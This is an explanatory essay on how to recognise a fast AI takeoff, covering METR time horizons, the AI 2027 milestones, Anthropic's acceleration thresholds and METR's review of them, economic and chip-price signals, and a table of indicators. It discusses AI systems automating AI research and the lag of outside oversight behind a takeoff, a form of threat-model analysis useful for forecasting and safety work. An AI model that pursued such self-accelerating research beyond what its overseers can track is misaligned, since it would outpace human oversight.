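Announcements can overstate how long a task an AI has completed. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. It is interested in work such as fixing a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what has already been tried. A swarm of AI agents may do hundreds of person-years of work on a neatly divided program without completing any single task that would take a person more than a few days.

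### The milestones of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario of a takeoff that takes months. The first main milestone is a "superhuman coder", which does all the programming of an AI company's best engineer, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Next is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for the rest of AI research, then a researcher far beyond any human, and finally a general superintelligence. The scenario puts the superhuman coder in March 2027 and the superintelligence in December 2027.

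The scenario is easy to check because its milestones come in a set order. A fast takeoff would look likely if the superhuman researcher followed the superhuman coder within about five months, as it does in the scenario, and much less likely if it took two years, even if the coder had arrived on time.

None of the four milestones is due yet, and the earlier predictions have had mixed results. In August 2025, progress seemed to be behind the scenario. Commenters in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, pointed out that the best score on a standard programming benchmark was about 75 percent, while the scenario predicted 85 percent for the end of that month. GPT-5's time horizon at 80 percent reliability was 25 minutes, while one of the scenario's curves reached four hours by the end of the year.

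By November 2026 Mowshowitz judged that the twofold speedup METR had found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario. Yet Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those in real work at OpenAI and Google. Both could be right, because AI can speed up research a good deal by doing short tasks for people who know what they want, well before it can do long tasks alone. If so, the twofold speedup is poor evidence that the superhuman coder is close.

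Other forecasts differ by years. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a simple model in which AI does 99 percent of AI R&D in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data in November and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Both forecasts concern when automation will happen, and takeoff could still be fast if it comes late.

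METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters whether, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow three times as fast as it had previously. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for better methods. A threefold acceleration would fit six years of the earlier growth into two, so this is a much stricter test than doubling the pace for a few months.

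### Thresholds that companies set in advance

Anthropic's safety policy commits the company to watch for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which it takes to mean that the pace roughly doubles. The company set this threshold in advance, but it can still change the wording and judge for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. In August, Anthropic called the risk low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less sure of this conclusion because its best tests could no longer distinguish between its models. Anthropic had also replaced its simple definitions of the thresholds with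 more detailed ones, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. More detail can make a threshold easier to check, but the result is less trustworthy when the company changes the wording as it approaches the threshold.

The August report said that AI was not yet doubling the pace of research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought its private estimate of just below two was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been passed.

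METR published its review 16 weeks after 15 July. At twice the earlier pace, progress that used to take more than seven months would have happened in those 16 weeks. In a fast takeoff, a warning that took as long to reach the public might come after much of the takeoff had happened.

The pace could double and then level off, so crossing the threshold would not necessarily mean a fast takeoff had begun. A second doubling within a year of the first, to four times the original pace, would be much harder to explain as steady progress.

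### Growth, productivity and jobs

Economic figures measure what AI does for people outside the AI companies, and a company can't improve them by training a model to do well on a test. If progress is steady, economic growth in rich countries should stay at a few percent a year, perhaps rising slowly. In a fast takeoff, growth would eventually far exceed any rate on record.

The latest US figures are ordinary. Axios reported in November 2026 that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November. The growth figure is high for the United States, but it partly reflects spending on data centres, which adds to output before any AI runs in them.

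Employment is the hardest of these figures to interpret, because a fast takeoff could destroy millions of jobs or be over before most employers had reorganised. Companies also have reasons to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

AI companies' revenue might move sooner, and Todd likes it as a measure because customers pay only for AI that they find useful. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Todd wondered whether this growth would last once Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI and could no longer grow by taking OpenAI's customers. Fortune reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had hardly changed in the two months to the end of November.

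The other figure is the rental price of AI chips, which usually falls by about 30 percent a year as chips improve. When Todd wrote, it had just risen by 30 percent in four months. He estimated that a chip renting for $2 an hour could run about ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. If AI workers became as good as office workers who earn $50 an hour, the same chip could do $500 worth of work an hour. Companies would then bid up its rental price long before national statistics recorded the extra output. But a chip shortage would also raise the price, even if AI had stopped improving.

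### Which signs would come early enough

Statistical offices publish their first estimate of a quarter's growth about a month after the quarter ends, so events in early July take nearly four months to appear in the data. A six-month takeoff that started in July would be more than half over by then. Figures for world output take even longer. Economic data can confirm a fast takeoff or help historians date it, but people who wait for the data will have little or no time to act.

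| Indicator | Fast takeoff predicts | Steady progress predicts | Latest reading | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings in computation found by AI | Large savings, each helping to find the next | Useful savings at the usual overall pace | Disclosed savings mostly small; no clear change in public records by August 2026 | Early, but companies can hide it |
| Research without human direction | Projects go from days to months within about a year | People give directions for years | METR thinks Mythos 5.2 unlikely to automate AI R&D fully | Early |
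| Pace of research inside companies | Doubles, then soon doubles again | Levels off | About 1.9 times the old pace at Anthropic | Early for the company, later for the public |
| Chip rental prices | Rise towards the value of human work | Fall about 30% a year | Up 30% in four months in early 2026 | Early |
| METR's time horizon | Each doubling is shorter than the last | One doubling every four months or so | About four months | Early, but hard to read for the first year |
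| Epoch Capabilities Index | Slope keeps rising | About 14 points a year | Record of 174 in November 2026 | During takeoff |
| Public discoveries | Faster in many fields, including program efficiency | Faster only in some fields | Sharply up in security, up in mathematics | During takeoff |
| *AI 2027* milestones | Months between them | Years between them | First one due in March 2027 | Early, if people recognise the first |
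| Growth, productivity and jobs | Growth far above any on record | A few percent a year | US growth 4.3%, productivity up 2.1%, unemployment 4.0% | Late |
| Large programs rebuilt in weeks | Common | Common | Several partial cases and at least one complete proof | Early, but says little |

The earliest signs of a fast takeoff are the hardest for outsiders to see. AI companies know how much computation their models have saved and how long those models can work without direction, while the public mostly sees benchmark scores and finished products. Regular outside reviews, like METR's at Anthropic, would do more to reveal a fast takeoff than another public benchmark, as long as the reviewers could publish their findings within weeks.

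### What would make fast software a better sign

A large program rebuilt in weeks comes last in the table because both futures predict it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a fast takeoff is starting, and that such a rebuild has a 95 percent chance of happening this year if it is and a 90 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, and seeing the rebuild raises the probability only to 10.5 percent. (All the probabilities here are invented.)

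A program that AI agents wrote quickly would be more informative if it met four further conditions. It should not be a copy of an existing program, so that the agents have to work out what it should do. Somebody should set the target in advance, for example by announcing in January that agents will release a new kind of database by March and that it will beat the best existing one on a named test. People outside the company should adopt the program and keep using it, because a year of real use exposes faults that tests miss. Finally, the program should change something outside software, such as the cost of designing a drug or a chip.

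Suppose a project that met all four conditions had a 40 percent chance of happening this year in a fast takeoff and a 5 percent chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio would be 8, and seeing such a project would raise the same person's probability of a fast takeoff from 10 to 47 percent. But adoption and effects outside software take time to appear, perhaps longer than the takeoff itself.

For an early warning, an observer could replace those two conditions with a quicker test of whether the new software reduces the computation needed to train AI. Suppose a company said in advance that its agents would try to halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, and they did it in a month with a method nobody had published. One such success might be due to luck or an easy target. But if the model trained with that method halved the computation again in three weeks, and the next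 model did so in two weeks, the time needed for each halving would be shrinking.
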